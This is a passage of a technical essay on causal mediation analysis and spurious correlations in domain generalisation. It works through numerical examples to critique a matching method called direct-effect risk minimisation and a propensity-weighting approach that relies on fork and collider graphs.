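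Different versions of an effect can have very different values. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, simulated a population in which the indirect effect was 0.675 with the treatment switched off and 4.03 with it switched on. In a linear model without interactions, every version of the direct effect equals the coefficient on A → B, and every version of the indirect effect equals the product of the coefficients on A → M and M → B.

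One of Pearl's reasons for caring about direct effects also applies to new domains. Some researchers suspected that a contraceptive pill caused thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant without it. The direct effect is a biological relation that does not depend on marital status or culture, so Pearl calls it transportable.

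### Conditions for computing an indirect effect

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so nobody sees B(1, M(0)), the outcome with the drug and the aspirin dose that goes with its absence. Computing its average takes more assumptions than computing a total effect. Imai and colleagues call theirs sequential ignorability. Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in Presence of Multiple Mediators Uncausally Related*, put it in plain terms. After adjustment for a set W of recorded variables that A does not affect,

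- there is no unblocked confounding between A and B
- there is none between A and M
- there is none between M and B among cases with the same A
- no variable that A affects influences both M and B, whether or not anyone recorded it

Overlap has to hold too, so every value of M must occur with every value of A at each w. Under these conditions,

$$NDE = \sum_{w,m} [E(B \mid 1, m, w) - E(B \mid 0, m, w)]\, P(m \mid A{=}0, w)\, P(w)$$

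$$NIE = \sum_{w,m} E(B \mid 0, m, w)\, [P(m \mid A{=}1, w) - P(m \mid A{=}0, w)]\, P(w)$$

where E(B | a, m, w) is the average outcome among cases with A = a, M = m and W = w. The direct effect compares drug with no drug at each dose, and weights the doses by how common they are without the drug. In the example that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The indirect effect keeps the recovery rates of untreated patients and changes only the mix of doses.

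Randomising A secures only the conditions on A and B and on A and M. Imai and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who randomly showed 136 students one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version raised the importance students gave to public order by 0.67 points and lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54. The experiment doesn't establish that the change in attitude caused the change in tolerance, because the experimenters randomised only the newscasts. Conservative students may care more about public order and also be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever newscast they saw. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Treatments and Latent Confounders* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine,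 where diet, habits and genes can influence both blood pressure (the mediator) and heart disease.

The fourth condition is the least obvious, because recording the variable that violates it does not help. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) attributes the result to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. For example, let L be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, let M copy L nine times out of ten, and let B be 1 exactly when A = 1 and M equals L. In one population, treatment A does not change anyone's L. In another, it flips everyone's L. L is a fair coin with or without the treatment in both populations, so they produce identical data, even in an experiment that randomises A and M. But the natural direct effect is 0.9 where L stays the same and 0.1 where it flips, because M(0) copies the value L had before the flip and B depends on the value after it.

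Adjusting for such an L requires an additional assumption. Imai and colleagues describe one from Robins, under which the direct effect of A on each individual is the same at every value of M. They also cite critics who called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

The many attributes of an image add a further complication. Suppose the label influences both the landscape and the lighting, and an unrecorded variable, such as the season, also influences both. The season then confounds the relation between landscape and image, because it also changes the lighting. Jérolon and colleagues show that the effect through landscape and lighting together can still be estimated from data, but estimating the effect through landscape alone requires more assumptions. Analysing one mediator at a time also counts the effect through the other as a direct effect of the label.

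No dataset can confirm that sequential ignorability holds. Imai and colleagues say that nobody can test it directly, even in a randomised experiment. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (Cheng, Guo and Liu, 2022) calls it unverifiable in most observational studies. A collection of photographs is observational data, because nobody randomised the animal or the landscape.

### Three origins of the correlation

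All of this presupposes that the attribute is a mediator in the first place. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish three mechanisms by which an attribute Z can go with the label Y without causing it:

- **The label changes the attribute**, Y → Z. In Colored MNIST, the program reads the label and then picks the colour.
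- **Both have a common cause**, Y ← U → Z. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing. Book reviews then have a more positive tone and also get more votes for being helpful.
- **Somebody selected the sample**, Y → S ← Z, where the dataset contains only cases with S = 1. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films reach that number but most romantic comedies do, genre goes with rating in the dataset.

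Confounding, mediation and selection can all produce the same figures. Suppose Y and Z are each 1 half the time and agree in 90% of cases. This happens if Y is a fair coin and Z copies it 90% of the time. It also happens if Y and Z each independently copy a hidden fair coin about 94.7% of the time, since both copies are then right or both wrong in 90% of cases. It can also happen if Y and Z are independent fair coins and somebody selects cases as the picture editor did with animals and landscapes.

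The three cases differ in what happens when the label is changed. If Y causes Z, setting Y to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Z = 1 from 10% to 90%. If a hidden coin causes both, changing Y has no effect on Z. The same is true if the correlation comes from selection, although changing Y may then change whether the case gets into the dataset. Z is a mediator only in the first case, so none of the correlation can be an indirect effect in the other two.

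Descriptions of image data often leave unclear how a correlation with the label arose. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) lists capture bias, environmental factors and geography as sources of spurious correlations. Geography usually acts as a common cause, as in the example of the two countries. Capture bias, which comes from how people take pictures, could involve a common cause, a mediator or selection. If a photographer leads the cow onto the grass, the background is an effect of the animal. If the photographer deletes the pictures of cows on sand, the correlation comes from selection. If the photographer only travels to Switzerland in summer, the place and season of the trip can be a common cause of the animal and the background.

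A correlation can have more than one origin. If half of the association between animal and landscape comes from the farmer's choice of pasture and half from the country, only the first half is an effect of the label. Estimating that share requires adjusting for the country.

Kaur and colleagues assume that a spurious attribute does not cause the label. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) drops this assumption and includes graphs in which an attribute causes the label or shares an unobserved confounder with it. If the attribute Z causes the label Y, then Z is a common cause of Y and the image X, which creates the backdoor path Y ← Z → X.

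### Two models with the same data

The consequences are easiest to see in a model with a single image feature F, which depends equally on label and attribute:

$$F = 0.5\,Y + 0.5\,Z$$

As before, Y and Z are fair coins that agree in 90% of cases. The data are then as follows, whichever of the two came first:

| Y | Z | F | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
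| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |

The average of F is 0.95 among cases with Y = 1 and 0.05 among cases with Y = 0, a difference of 0.9.

If Y causes Z, there is no backdoor path, and 0.9 is the total effect of the label on F. The direct effect is 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because changing Y from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Z = 1 by 0.8, and Z = 1 adds 0.5 to F.

If Z comes first and influences Y, setting Y does not change Z, which remains a fair coin. The average of F is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for Y = 1 and 0.25 for Y = 0, so the total effect is 0.5. The other 0.4 of the raw difference is confounding along Y ← Z → F. An analyst who mistook Z for a mediator would apply the formula for the indirect effect and get 0.4, although the true indirect effect is zero.

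The controlled direct effect is 0.5 in both models, at either value of Z, because the direction of the arrow between Y and Z does not affect the result when Z is held fixed. Treating Z as a mediator is therefore harmless here when estimating the direct effect, but wrong when estimating the total effect. Li and colleagues' training method aims at the direct effect, so they treat Z as a mediator even though they note that it is often only correlated with the label.

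Suppose Y and Z agree in only 10% of cases in a new domain. The raw difference falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If Y causes Z, the total effect also falls to 0.1, but if Z comes first, the total effect is still 0.5. The direct effect remains 0.5 in both models, and in this sense it is transportable, as long as the way Y and Z produce F does not change.

Even in this small model, the harmlessness requires that no hidden variable influences both Z and F, since otherwise holding Z fixed would open a path through that variable when Y causes Z. It also applies to the controlled direct effect but not always to the natural one. Suppose the rule for F is instead F = Y × Z, so that the label matters only when the attribute is present. The controlled direct effect is then 1 for Z = 1 and 0 for Z = 0 under either arrow. The natural direct effect averages these two numbers, with weights that depend on the arrow.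 If Y causes Z, the weight on Z = 1 is the probability that Z = 1 when Y = 0, so the effect is 0.1. If Z comes first, the weight and the effect are both 0.5.

Psychologists have long known the general fact behind the two models. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, point out that analysts measure mediation and confounding in the same way, by how much the coefficient of the cause changes when they add a third variable. For linear regression the change obeys an identity:

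*raw coefficient − adjusted coefficient = (slope of Z on Y) × (adjusted coefficient of Z)*

In the linear example, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8 × 0.5. The identity is algebraic, so it holds in any dataset. Researchers call the product an indirect effect if they believe Z is a mediator, or bias if they believe it is a confounder. MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that mediation and confounding are "identical statistically" and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

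Their third case, suppression, occurs when adding the variable makes the coefficient larger. If F were 0.5Y − 0.5Z, the raw coefficient would be 0.1 and the adjusted one still 0.5. If F were 0.4Y − 0.5Z, the raw coefficient would be zero. Baron and Kenny's popular procedure looks for mediation only if the raw coefficient differs from zero. Imai and colleagues show that this check is unnecessary, since an indirect effect can cancel a direct one. The contraceptive pill could be an example, if the pregnancies it prevents would have caused as many cases of thrombosis as the pill itself does.

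"Conceptual grounds" here means knowledge from outside the table, such as knowing that the landscape was there before the animal arrived, or having an experiment that assigns Y by coin toss and then records Z. In that experiment, Y and Z would still agree 90% of the time if Y causes Z, but only 50% of the time if it doesn't. Data from several domains can replace such knowledge only under special conditions, according to Kaur and colleagues.

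### Cases that do not fit

Both models assume that the label shapes the image, but labels from human annotators often do not. Suppose the animal D (1 for a cow) and the background Z (1 for grass) are independent, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5, and the image feature is F = 0.5D + 0.5Z. An annotator looks at each picture and assigns a label Y. In 80% of pictures the animal is clear and the annotator labels it correctly. In the other 20% the animal is too blurred to recognise, so the annotator goes by the background. The label then matches the animal in 90% of pictures and the background in 60%.

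This correlation between label and background arises because the background affects the label through the image (Z → X → Y). Treating Z as a mediator between Y and X also gives the wrong direct effect. Among pictures with the same background, F is about 0.42 higher when the label is "cow", and the formula would report this difference as the label's direct effect. The true effect is zero, because the picture existed before the label and correcting a label does not change any pixels. If the label were instead defined as the animal actually present, its direct effect on F would be 0.5 and its correlation with the background would be zero, but the dataset does not record that animal.

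Votes on product reviews have the same structure. Veitch and colleagues take the number of "helpful" votes as the label, the text as the input and the sentiment of the review as the attribute. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that attracts more votes because of its detail, and in that case sentiment affects the label. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a predictor should use this kind of dependence, because the answer depends on the application.

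They also describe a dependence that belongs to none of the three origins. Suppose a film's genre and its rating are unrelated overall, but the comedian Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Among reviews that mention Sandler, genre and rating are correlated. The text is a collider between them, and a predictor conditions on it by taking it as input.

Even where the label does cause the image, which effects count as direct depends on which mediators one lists. Imai and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine. A virologist would name antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might name the consent form, because parents who have read about the risks may skip the second dose. The effect through antibodies is then indirect for the virologist but direct for the social scientist. In some graphs, the natural direct effect is undefined even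 when the list of mediators is fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example where this happens because it is unclear whether the effect starts before or after another variable between cause and outcome.

In the original Colored MNIST recipe, changing a label before the program picks the colour can change the colour but not the shape. The label therefore has no direct effect on the image, only an indirect one through colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time only because of the backdoor path Y ← D → X. In the two-bit version by Kamath and colleagues, the label produces the shape, so changing the label from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the matching shape from 25% to 75%, and this effect does not pass through colour. A method that removes whatever passes through colour keeps the shape in both versions, even though the shape is an effect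 of the label only in the two-bit version.

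## The case for treating an unexplained correlation as an indirect effect

Researchers often cannot tell whether a correlation between a label and an attribute comes from mediation, confounding or selection. Li and colleagues propose treating the correlation as an indirect effect of the label on the image in all such cases. Their method, direct-effect risk minimisation (DRM), is meant to remove this effect so that a network learns only the direct one. DRM does very well on several benchmarks, but these results do not fill the gaps in its causal argument.

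### The argument

Li and colleagues develop the argument with cows and camels. It has seven steps:

1. The animal (Y) and the background (Z) both affect the image (X).
2. Cows and grass are correlated, but the presence of a cow does not cause grass to be there.
3. Without human knowledge, however, "it is reasonable to interpret this correlation as an indirect causal effect", Y → Z → X.
4. Under this interpretation, Z can include every confounder of Y and X.
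5. So there is no unblocked backdoor path between Y and X.
6. The domain changes how the background depends on the animal (E → Z), but not how the animal directly affects the image (Y → X).
7. A model that learns only the direct effect therefore has the lowest error in its worst domain.

As a claim about the world, step 3 contradicts step 2. Li and colleagues seem to mean it as a claim about what a network can learn from the data. They have a point, because pooled data on Y, Z and X can look the same whichever way the arrow between Y and Z runs. But for the same reason, one could just as reasonably interpret the correlation as confounding, Y ← Z → X, which would mean there is a backdoor path, contrary to step 5.

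A more defensible version of the argument is that the direction of the arrow doesn't matter. In the earlier example with F = 0.5Y + 0.5Z, holding Z fixed gave the same controlled direct effect whichever way the arrow ran, as long as no hidden variable influenced both Z and the image. This version avoids interpreting the correlation as an indirect effect, but it still needs the condition about hidden variables, which is missing from the seven steps.

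The method also relies on human knowledge, despite the phrase "without human knowledge", because someone has to decide that the network should ignore whatever varies between the training domains. In a version of Colored MNIST where shape agreed with the label at different rates in the two training domains, while colour agreed at the same rate in both, DRM would treat shape as the background and remove it.

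### Recovering the attribute from the domain

Typical datasets don't include Z, so the method has to recover it from the images. In the assumed graph, the image gives no further information about the domain once Y and Z are known, so a network that predicts the domain needs only those two. Li and colleagues train two networks together. An extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, Ẑ, and a classifier predicts the image's training domain from Ẑ and the true label. Training minimises the classifier's error, so it favours an extractor that records whatever attribute has a relation to the label that changes across domains.

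In Colored MNIST, the two training domains have the same proportions of red and green images and of each label, so neither colour nor label alone gives any information about the domain, but the two together do. If colour agrees with the label, the probability that the image came from the first domain is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If they disagree, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. The best possible classifier would identify the domain of 55% of the images, compared with 50% by guessing, and the extractor has to find colour from this small difference.

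Other methods train a domain classifier for the opposite purpose, to find features from which no classifier can identify the domain. They train the classifier to minimise its error and the feature network to maximise that error. DRM trains both networks to minimise the error, which Li and colleagues consider easier and more stable.

### Matching

For each image in a training batch, the algorithm then finds the image with the most similar Ẑ among those with a different label and adds it to the batch. It adds these partners with a probability that depends on how common each label is, so that the label frequencies don't change. Researchers can train on the enlarged batch with ERM or any other method.

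In an example set of 1,000 images from the first domain of Colored MNIST, 450 images with label 1 are red and 50 are green, while 50 images with label 0 are red and 450 are green. If Ẑ records colour exactly, each of the 450 red images with label 1 is matched with one of the 50 red images with label 0. After matching, each label appears 500 times among the red images and 500 times among the green ones. Colour then agrees with the label half the time, while shape still agrees with it 75% of the time. However, half of the matched set consists of only 100 different images, each appearing about ten times.

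Matching aims at what Li and colleagues call the balanced distribution:

$$P_B(X, Y, Z) = P(X \mid Y, Z)\,P(Y)\,P(Z)$$

Label and attribute are independent in this distribution, but each is as common as before. The average difference in an image feature between the two labels is then a controlled direct effect, averaged over the values of Z. *Optimal Adjustment Sets for Nonparametric Estimation of Weighted Controlled Direct Effect* studies such averages. Li and colleagues cite Pearl's natural direct effect, which can be very different. In the earlier example with F = Y × Z, where the label causes the attribute, the natural direct effect is 0.1, but matching would give 0.5.

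Matching also changes which network researchers keep. They usually train many networks with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set of held-out images. Under the rules of DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing methods consistently, Li and colleagues could take validation images only from the training domains. In those images, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the usual procedure favours a network that relies on colour. Li and colleagues therefore match the validation set too, so that shape becomes the better predictor.

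### Results on correlation shift

Li and colleagues ran DRM and 14 other methods on five datasets in which an attribute agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain. They trained on each pair of domains and tested on the third. The 10% domain is the hardest test because the correlation is strong in both training domains and reversed in the test domain.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | ERM, worst domain | Best other method | DRM |
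|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit group | colour | 10.0% | 10.5% | 69.7% |
| 3DShapes | floor hue | orientation | 10.1% | 10.8% | 74.5% |
| DSprites | horizontal position | vertical position | 13.8% | 15.0% | 73.3% |
| CelebA-HB | no beard | hat | 16.8% | 23.5% | 61.0% |
| CelebA-NS | smiling | necktie | 21.1% | 27.6% | 59.9% |

The two CelebA datasets contain photographs of celebrities' faces, and the two datasets above them in the table contain computer-generated shapes. On Colored MNIST, DRM's accuracy comes within about five percentage points of the 75% achievable from shape alone, while none of the 14 other methods does appreciably better than a rule based only on colour.

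Li and colleagues also tested the two uses of matching separately on Colored MNIST. They applied each use to ERM and to three methods that add a penalty to ERM: invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues; VREx, which penalises differences in error between domains; and CORAL, which penalises differences in feature statistics.

| Method | Neither | Matched validation | Matched validation and training |
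|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| VREx | 10.2% | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 33.2% | 68.0% |

The most surprising results are in the middle column, where the training is unchanged and the researchers change only which network they keep. This accounts for about two thirds of VREx's total improvement. Evidently, ordinary training had produced some networks that relied less on colour, but the usual validation set led researchers to discard them. With both kinds of matching, the choice of method hardly matters. ERM does slightly better, but the differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the results.

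Removing a correlation reduces performance when the correlation still holds at test time. Li and colleagues note that ERM is the best choice if the correlation is the same in training and test. In their experiments the loss is small. In the two easier domains of Colored MNIST, DRM scores 71.4% and 72.4%, compared with 71.7% and 72.9% for ERM. The largest loss on CelebA-HB is 2.5 points, in the domain where hat and label agree 80% of the time.

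Matching has little to correct on datasets with mainly diversity shift. DRM scores 0.7 points below ERM on PACS (84.8% vs. 85.5%) and 0.8 points below it on Office-Home, a benchmark of household objects in several styles (65.7% vs. 66.5%), but 2.1 points above it on the wildlife camera images. Li and colleagues report an average across seven DomainBed datasets of 69.5% for DRM and 66.6% for ERM. Nearly all of that gain comes from Colored MNIST, without which the averages are 69.2% and 69.1%.

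### A theorem in an early version

In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues supported step 7 with a theorem. It states that, with high probability, every model h satisfies

$$R^{test}(h) \le \hat R_B(h) + \text{sampling term} + \varepsilon + \lambda$$

where R̂_B(h) is the average error of h on balanced training data. The term ε is the largest distance between a training domain and the test domain, defined as twice the largest difference in how often any one classifier outputs 1 in the two. The term λ is the lowest sum that a single model can achieve of its error in the test domain and its error on balanced data. The proof assumes that no image is more probable under the balanced distribution than under both the training and the test distribution. Nobody can check this without knowing the test domain.

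Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption, at least when reduced to shape and colour, but the bound is too loose to be useful. A classifier that outputs 1 when shape and colour indicate the same label does so for 70% of images in the first training domain and 30% in the test domain, so ε is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The best single model uses only shape, and its error is 0.25 both in the test domain and on balanced data, so λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only that the shape rule's error is at most 0.25 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.55, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. A tighter upper bound of this kind still would not prove that the model with the lowest balanced error also has the lowest worst-case error.

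The last revision of Li and colleagues' preprint, submitted in March 2023, no longer contains the theorem. Its abstract introduces the claim about worst-case risk with "We argue that". The abstract of the version published in 2024 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, states the claim without those words.

The claim isn't true in general, even if the graph is right and the matching is perfect. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the share of each standing on grass rather than sand can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the domain. On grass, every cow looks like a cow, but so do 40% of camels, because the grass hides their legs. On sand, every camel looks like a camel, but so do 40% of cows. A classifier trained on balanced data goes by what the animal looks like. Its error is 20% on balanced data, but 40% in a domain where all the camels stand on grass and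 all the cows on sand. A second classifier does the same, except that it answers "camel" for a random two sevenths of the animals that look like cows on grass, and "cow" for a random two sevenths of those that look like camels on sand. Its error is two sevenths (29%) in every domain, which is higher than the first classifier's error on balanced data but lower than its error in the worst domain.

The claim holds in Colored MNIST because colour doesn't make a digit's shape harder to recognise. Step 7 therefore needs a condition on how the attribute affects the evidence for each label, as well as the assumption that the direct effect is stable.

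### Z as defined and Z as found

The claim in step 4 that Z can include every confounder is true by definition, because Z can be defined as everything that influences both label and image. However, the method matches on Ẑ, the output of a trained network, and defining Z this way doesn't ensure that Ẑ equals Z.

A confounder whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains does not help predict the domain, so an extractor trained to predict the domain need not encode it. Suppose Colored MNIST also had a background texture that agreed with the label in 90% of images in both training domains and was independent of colour given the label. After matching on colour, colour would agree with the label 50% of the time, shape 75% and texture still 90%. ERM on the matched data would learn to predict the label from texture, and a model that did so would also score best on the matched validation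 set. If texture agreed with the label only 10% of the time in a new domain, accuracy would fall to 10%, as it did with colour before matching.

More training domains help only if they differ in the relevant attribute. In line with this, *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) reports that trained models' predictions approach those of an optimal model as the distribution shift in the training data increases.

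Extraction also has to be accurate. Suppose Ẑ records the right colour for 90% of the images, with errors that do not depend on the label. In the first training domain, many of the "red" images with label 0 would actually be green. After matching, colour would still agree with the label in about 74% of cases, almost as often as shape does, so the network could still rely considerably on colour.

The extractor could also make the opposite error and record shape as well as colour, because the training objective rewards it for recording colour but does not penalise it for adding shape. If Ẑ contained both, each image would be paired with one that has the same shape and colour but a different label. Such pairs exist in Colored MNIST because a quarter of the labels are wrong, and training on them would remove the useful correlation between shape and label along with the misleading one between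 colour and label.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that their extractor avoided these problems. When they reduced Ẑ to two dimensions for the CelebA images, photographs with hats formed one cluster and photographs with neckties formed another. The networks trained by ERM attended to the hat or tie, whereas those trained by DRM attended to the chin or mouth. But Li and colleagues could check this only because CelebA records hats and ties, and the method is meant for datasets where nobody has recorded the attribute.

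### Removing a pathway is not backdoor adjustment

In the graph Y → Z → X with a direct arrow Y → X, no arrow enters the label Y, so there are no backdoor paths to block. Step 5 is therefore correct for this graph, but only because step 3 represents every correlation as an arrow out of Y, so the result doesn't show whether there is confounding in the data.

If the label Y affects the image partly through Z, then Z is a mediator, and matching on it satisfies neither the backdoor criterion nor the wider criterion of Shpitser and colleagues. Matching blocks the path through Z, which is appropriate for estimating a direct effect but does not remove confounding. If instead Z → Y, matching on Z is backdoor adjustment, but there is no indirect effect to remove.

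A single variable cannot be both mediator and confounder, because a causal graph has no cycles. But Z could stand for several variables, such as the country, which influences the animal, and the pasture a farmer chose for that animal. The single path Y → Z → X then no longer describes the situation. Matching on all of these variables may still give the direct effect, depending on whether anything else influences both them and the image.

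Differences in label frequency between domains create another backdoor path. Li and colleagues define correlation shift for domains in which each label is equally common, so E has no arrow to Y. If tumours are more common in one hospital than another, or cows in one country than another, that arrow exists, and the path is Y ← E → Z → X.

The balanced distribution does not fully deal with this path. Suppose 80% of the animals in one country are cows and 90% of the landscapes are grass, while in another country the figures are 20% and 10%. Animal and landscape are independent within each country, so balancing within countries changes nothing, and each country keeps its own label frequencies. The pooled data still link cows with grass. If both countries contribute the same number of pictures, 74% of the pictures with grass show a cow. In a third country with 20% cows and 90% grass, a classifier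 that predicts a cow for every picture with grass, and another animal otherwise, would be right only 26% of the time. Removing this correlation requires giving each label the same frequency in every domain or including the domain in the adjustment set.

### An attribute that is a collider

Matching can also create an error where there was none. Suppose a fence (Z) appears in an image if the animal is a cow (Y = 1) or if there is a road nearby (U = 1), where Y and U are independent fair coins. Another feature of the image, F = 0.5Y + 0.5U, depends on the animal and the road but not on the fence. The graph contains Y → Z ← U → X and the direct arrow Y → X.

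| Cow (Y) | Road (U) | Fence (Z) | F | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The direct effect of the label on F is 0.5, and the raw difference is correct, since F averages 0.75 among the cows and 0.25 among the camels. When we hold the fence fixed and compare only pictures with a fence, F averages 0.75 for cows and 0.5 for camels, so the apparent direct effect is 0.25. This happens because a camel behind a fence always has a road nearby, while a cow behind a fence has one only half the time. Among pictures without a fence, there are no cows to compare with the camels.

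The algorithm does not limit how different two matched images may be, so it would still match each camel without a fence to a cow with one. With these forced matches, F averages 0.75 for cows and 0.375 for camels, a difference of 0.375. This difference depends on how many cases lack a proper match, so it does not estimate any particular effect.

Li and colleagues could reply that Z should also include the road. If fences are more common in some domains than in others, the road may help the extractor predict the domain, because it accounts for some of the fences. Matching on both fence and road gives the correct 0.5 near roads. Away from roads there is still no match, because every cow there has a fence and no camel does.

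### Matching without mediation

The CelebA experiments are the best reply to these objections. Li and colleagues created the correlation between hats and clean-shaven faces by selecting photographs so that hat and label agreed at the chosen rate. Neither attribute causes the other, and the correlation came entirely from selection (Y → S ← Z) rather than from an indirect effect. Matching still raised accuracy in the worst domain from 16.8% to 61.0%.

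In the graph, selecting photographs opens the path Y → S ← Z → X, and holding Z fixed blocks it again. If selection depends only on label and hat, photographs with a given label and hat status look the same in the selected sample as in the full collection. The balanced distribution is therefore the same as if the label had caused the hat, or as if a hidden variable had influenced only the label and the hat.

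Matching works when the extractor finds the attribute, both labels occur with each of its values, images with a given label and attribute look alike in every domain, and labels are either equally common across domains or corrected for the difference. None of these conditions involves mediation, so a researcher can defend DRM on these grounds without the interpretation in step 3.

The CelebA experiments, however, meet most of these conditions by design. The relation between hat and label differs between the training domains, so the extractor can find it, and it is the only relation that the selection was meant to change in the test domain. The label's correlations with other attributes, such as sex, probably stay the same in all three domains. Hardly any women have beards, so a network could recognise many of the "no beard" faces by recognising women, and neither matching nor the test would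 reveal this. The experiments show that DRM can remove an attribute whose correlation with the label varies in training, but they do not test for confounders whose correlation stays constant.

Matching may still be unsafe when the causal graph is unknown, despite its success on CelebA. Schrouff and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that balancing data is not equivalent to deleting an arrow from the graph. In the fence example, deleting the arrow from cow to fence would leave cow and road independent, but among the pictures with a fence, matching leaves a road near every camel and only half of the cows. Schrouff and colleagues also find that balancing can interfere with penalties that researchers add to training on the assumption that the arrow is gone. They advise against balancing by default and recommend choosing a remedy based on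 the application's causal graph.

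## How a wrong graph leads to the wrong adjustment

Schrouff and colleagues advise choosing a remedy to fit the causal graph. This helps only if the graph is right, because an adjustment that removes bias under one graph can create it under another. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example, although its reasons for preferring one of its two graphs are weak.

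### A fork and a collider

Their graphs describe how a network learns from images, not how the images came about. The network takes an image X and computes an invariant feature C, such as a digit's shape, and an attribute Z, such as its colour. C determines the label Y. The graphs therefore contain C ← X → Z and C → Y, and the aim is to estimate the effect of C on Y. The reason Z is associated with Y remains open.

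In the fork graph, a hidden common cause U influences both Z and Y (Z ← U → Y). The only backdoor path is then C ← X → Z ← U → Y. Z is a collider on this path and blocks it unless we adjust for Z.

In the collider graph, Z and Y both affect R, the representation the network learns, because training uses the true labels as well as the features. Qin and colleagues treat R as held fixed, which opens the path C ← X → Z → R ← Y. Adjusting for Z closes it.

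As an example, suppose C has no effect on Y, and C copies a fair coin X. In the fork graph, let U be another fair coin, let Z be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4U, and let Y copy U 90% of the time. In the collider graph, let Z copy X 90% of the time, let Y be a fair coin, and let R be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4Y. The difference in P(Y = 1) between C = 1 and C = 0 should be zero in both graphs, but it depends on the adjustment:

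| Graph | Without adjusting for Z | Adjusting for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0 | −0.15 |
| Collider, with R held fixed | −0.14 | 0 |

In an appendix, Qin and colleagues recommend that researchers who don't know the type of correlation adjust for another variable that blocks the path whichever type it is. Here the only such variable is X. But the network computes C from X, so C would hardly vary once X was fixed, and there would be no overlap.

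Neither graph is convincing. The fork has an arrow from U into Z, although the network computes Z from the image. A hidden cause of an image's colour has to act on the pixels, so the arrow should go into X. The backdoor path is then C ← X ← U → Y, which has no collider, so it is open before any adjustment.

The collider graph also has an arrow from C into R, so holding R fixed opens the path C → R ← Y too, and adjusting for Z does not close it. If R is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.2C + 0.2Z + 0.4Y in the example, the difference among cases with the same Z and R is between −0.06 and −0.13, although C still has no effect. R is an effect of the outcome, and both Pearl's criterion and the wider one of Shpitser and colleagues exclude such variables from the adjustment set.

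When Qin and colleagues apply the adjustment formula with Z as the adjustment set, they do not hold R fixed. Their graph then implies that Y is independent of Z given C, so P(y | c, z) equals P(y | c) and the formula changes nothing. The graph also cannot explain the original Colored MNIST data, where colour predicts the label even among images of the same digit. That correlation was in the dataset before anyone trained a network on it, so it cannot come from R.

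### Why the failure of ERM fits both graphs

Qin and colleagues chose the collider graph because of an experiment. They made a biased version of Colored MNIST in which, for example, 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. ERM was more than 95% accurate when training and test images had the same distribution. When they trained it on biased images and tested it on unbiased ones, its accuracy fell sharply. Their reasoning was as follows:

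1. Under the fork graph, there is no confounding between C and Y.
2. Without confounding, the average of Y given C is the same in every domain, so a model can generalise.
3. ERM did not generalise.
4. So the fork graph is wrong, and the collider graph is right.

Step 2 is about a model that uses only C, whereas ERM can also use Z. In the fork example, C carries no information about Y, but guessing that Y equals Z is right 66% of the time because Y and Z both depend on U. ERM would learn this rule. If U had the opposite effect on Z in a new domain, the rule would be right only 34% of the time, although the average of Y given C would still be 0.5. The fork therefore causes ERM to fail under this graph too.

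*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues that the causal properties of a process are not properties of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so ERM could not recover them even with unlimited training data from one distribution. One should expect ERM to fail under many different graphs, so its failure cannot identify which graph is correct.

### Weighting by propensity score

To adjust for Z, Qin and colleagues weight each image by the inverse of its propensity score, P(C | Z), which is the probability of the image's invariant feature given its attribute. The method has four steps:

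1. Split each image into high frequencies (fine detail) and low frequencies (broad areas of colour and brightness). The high frequencies stand for C and the low ones for Z.
2. Turn both parts into features with the same encoder, and sort each kind of feature into clusters.
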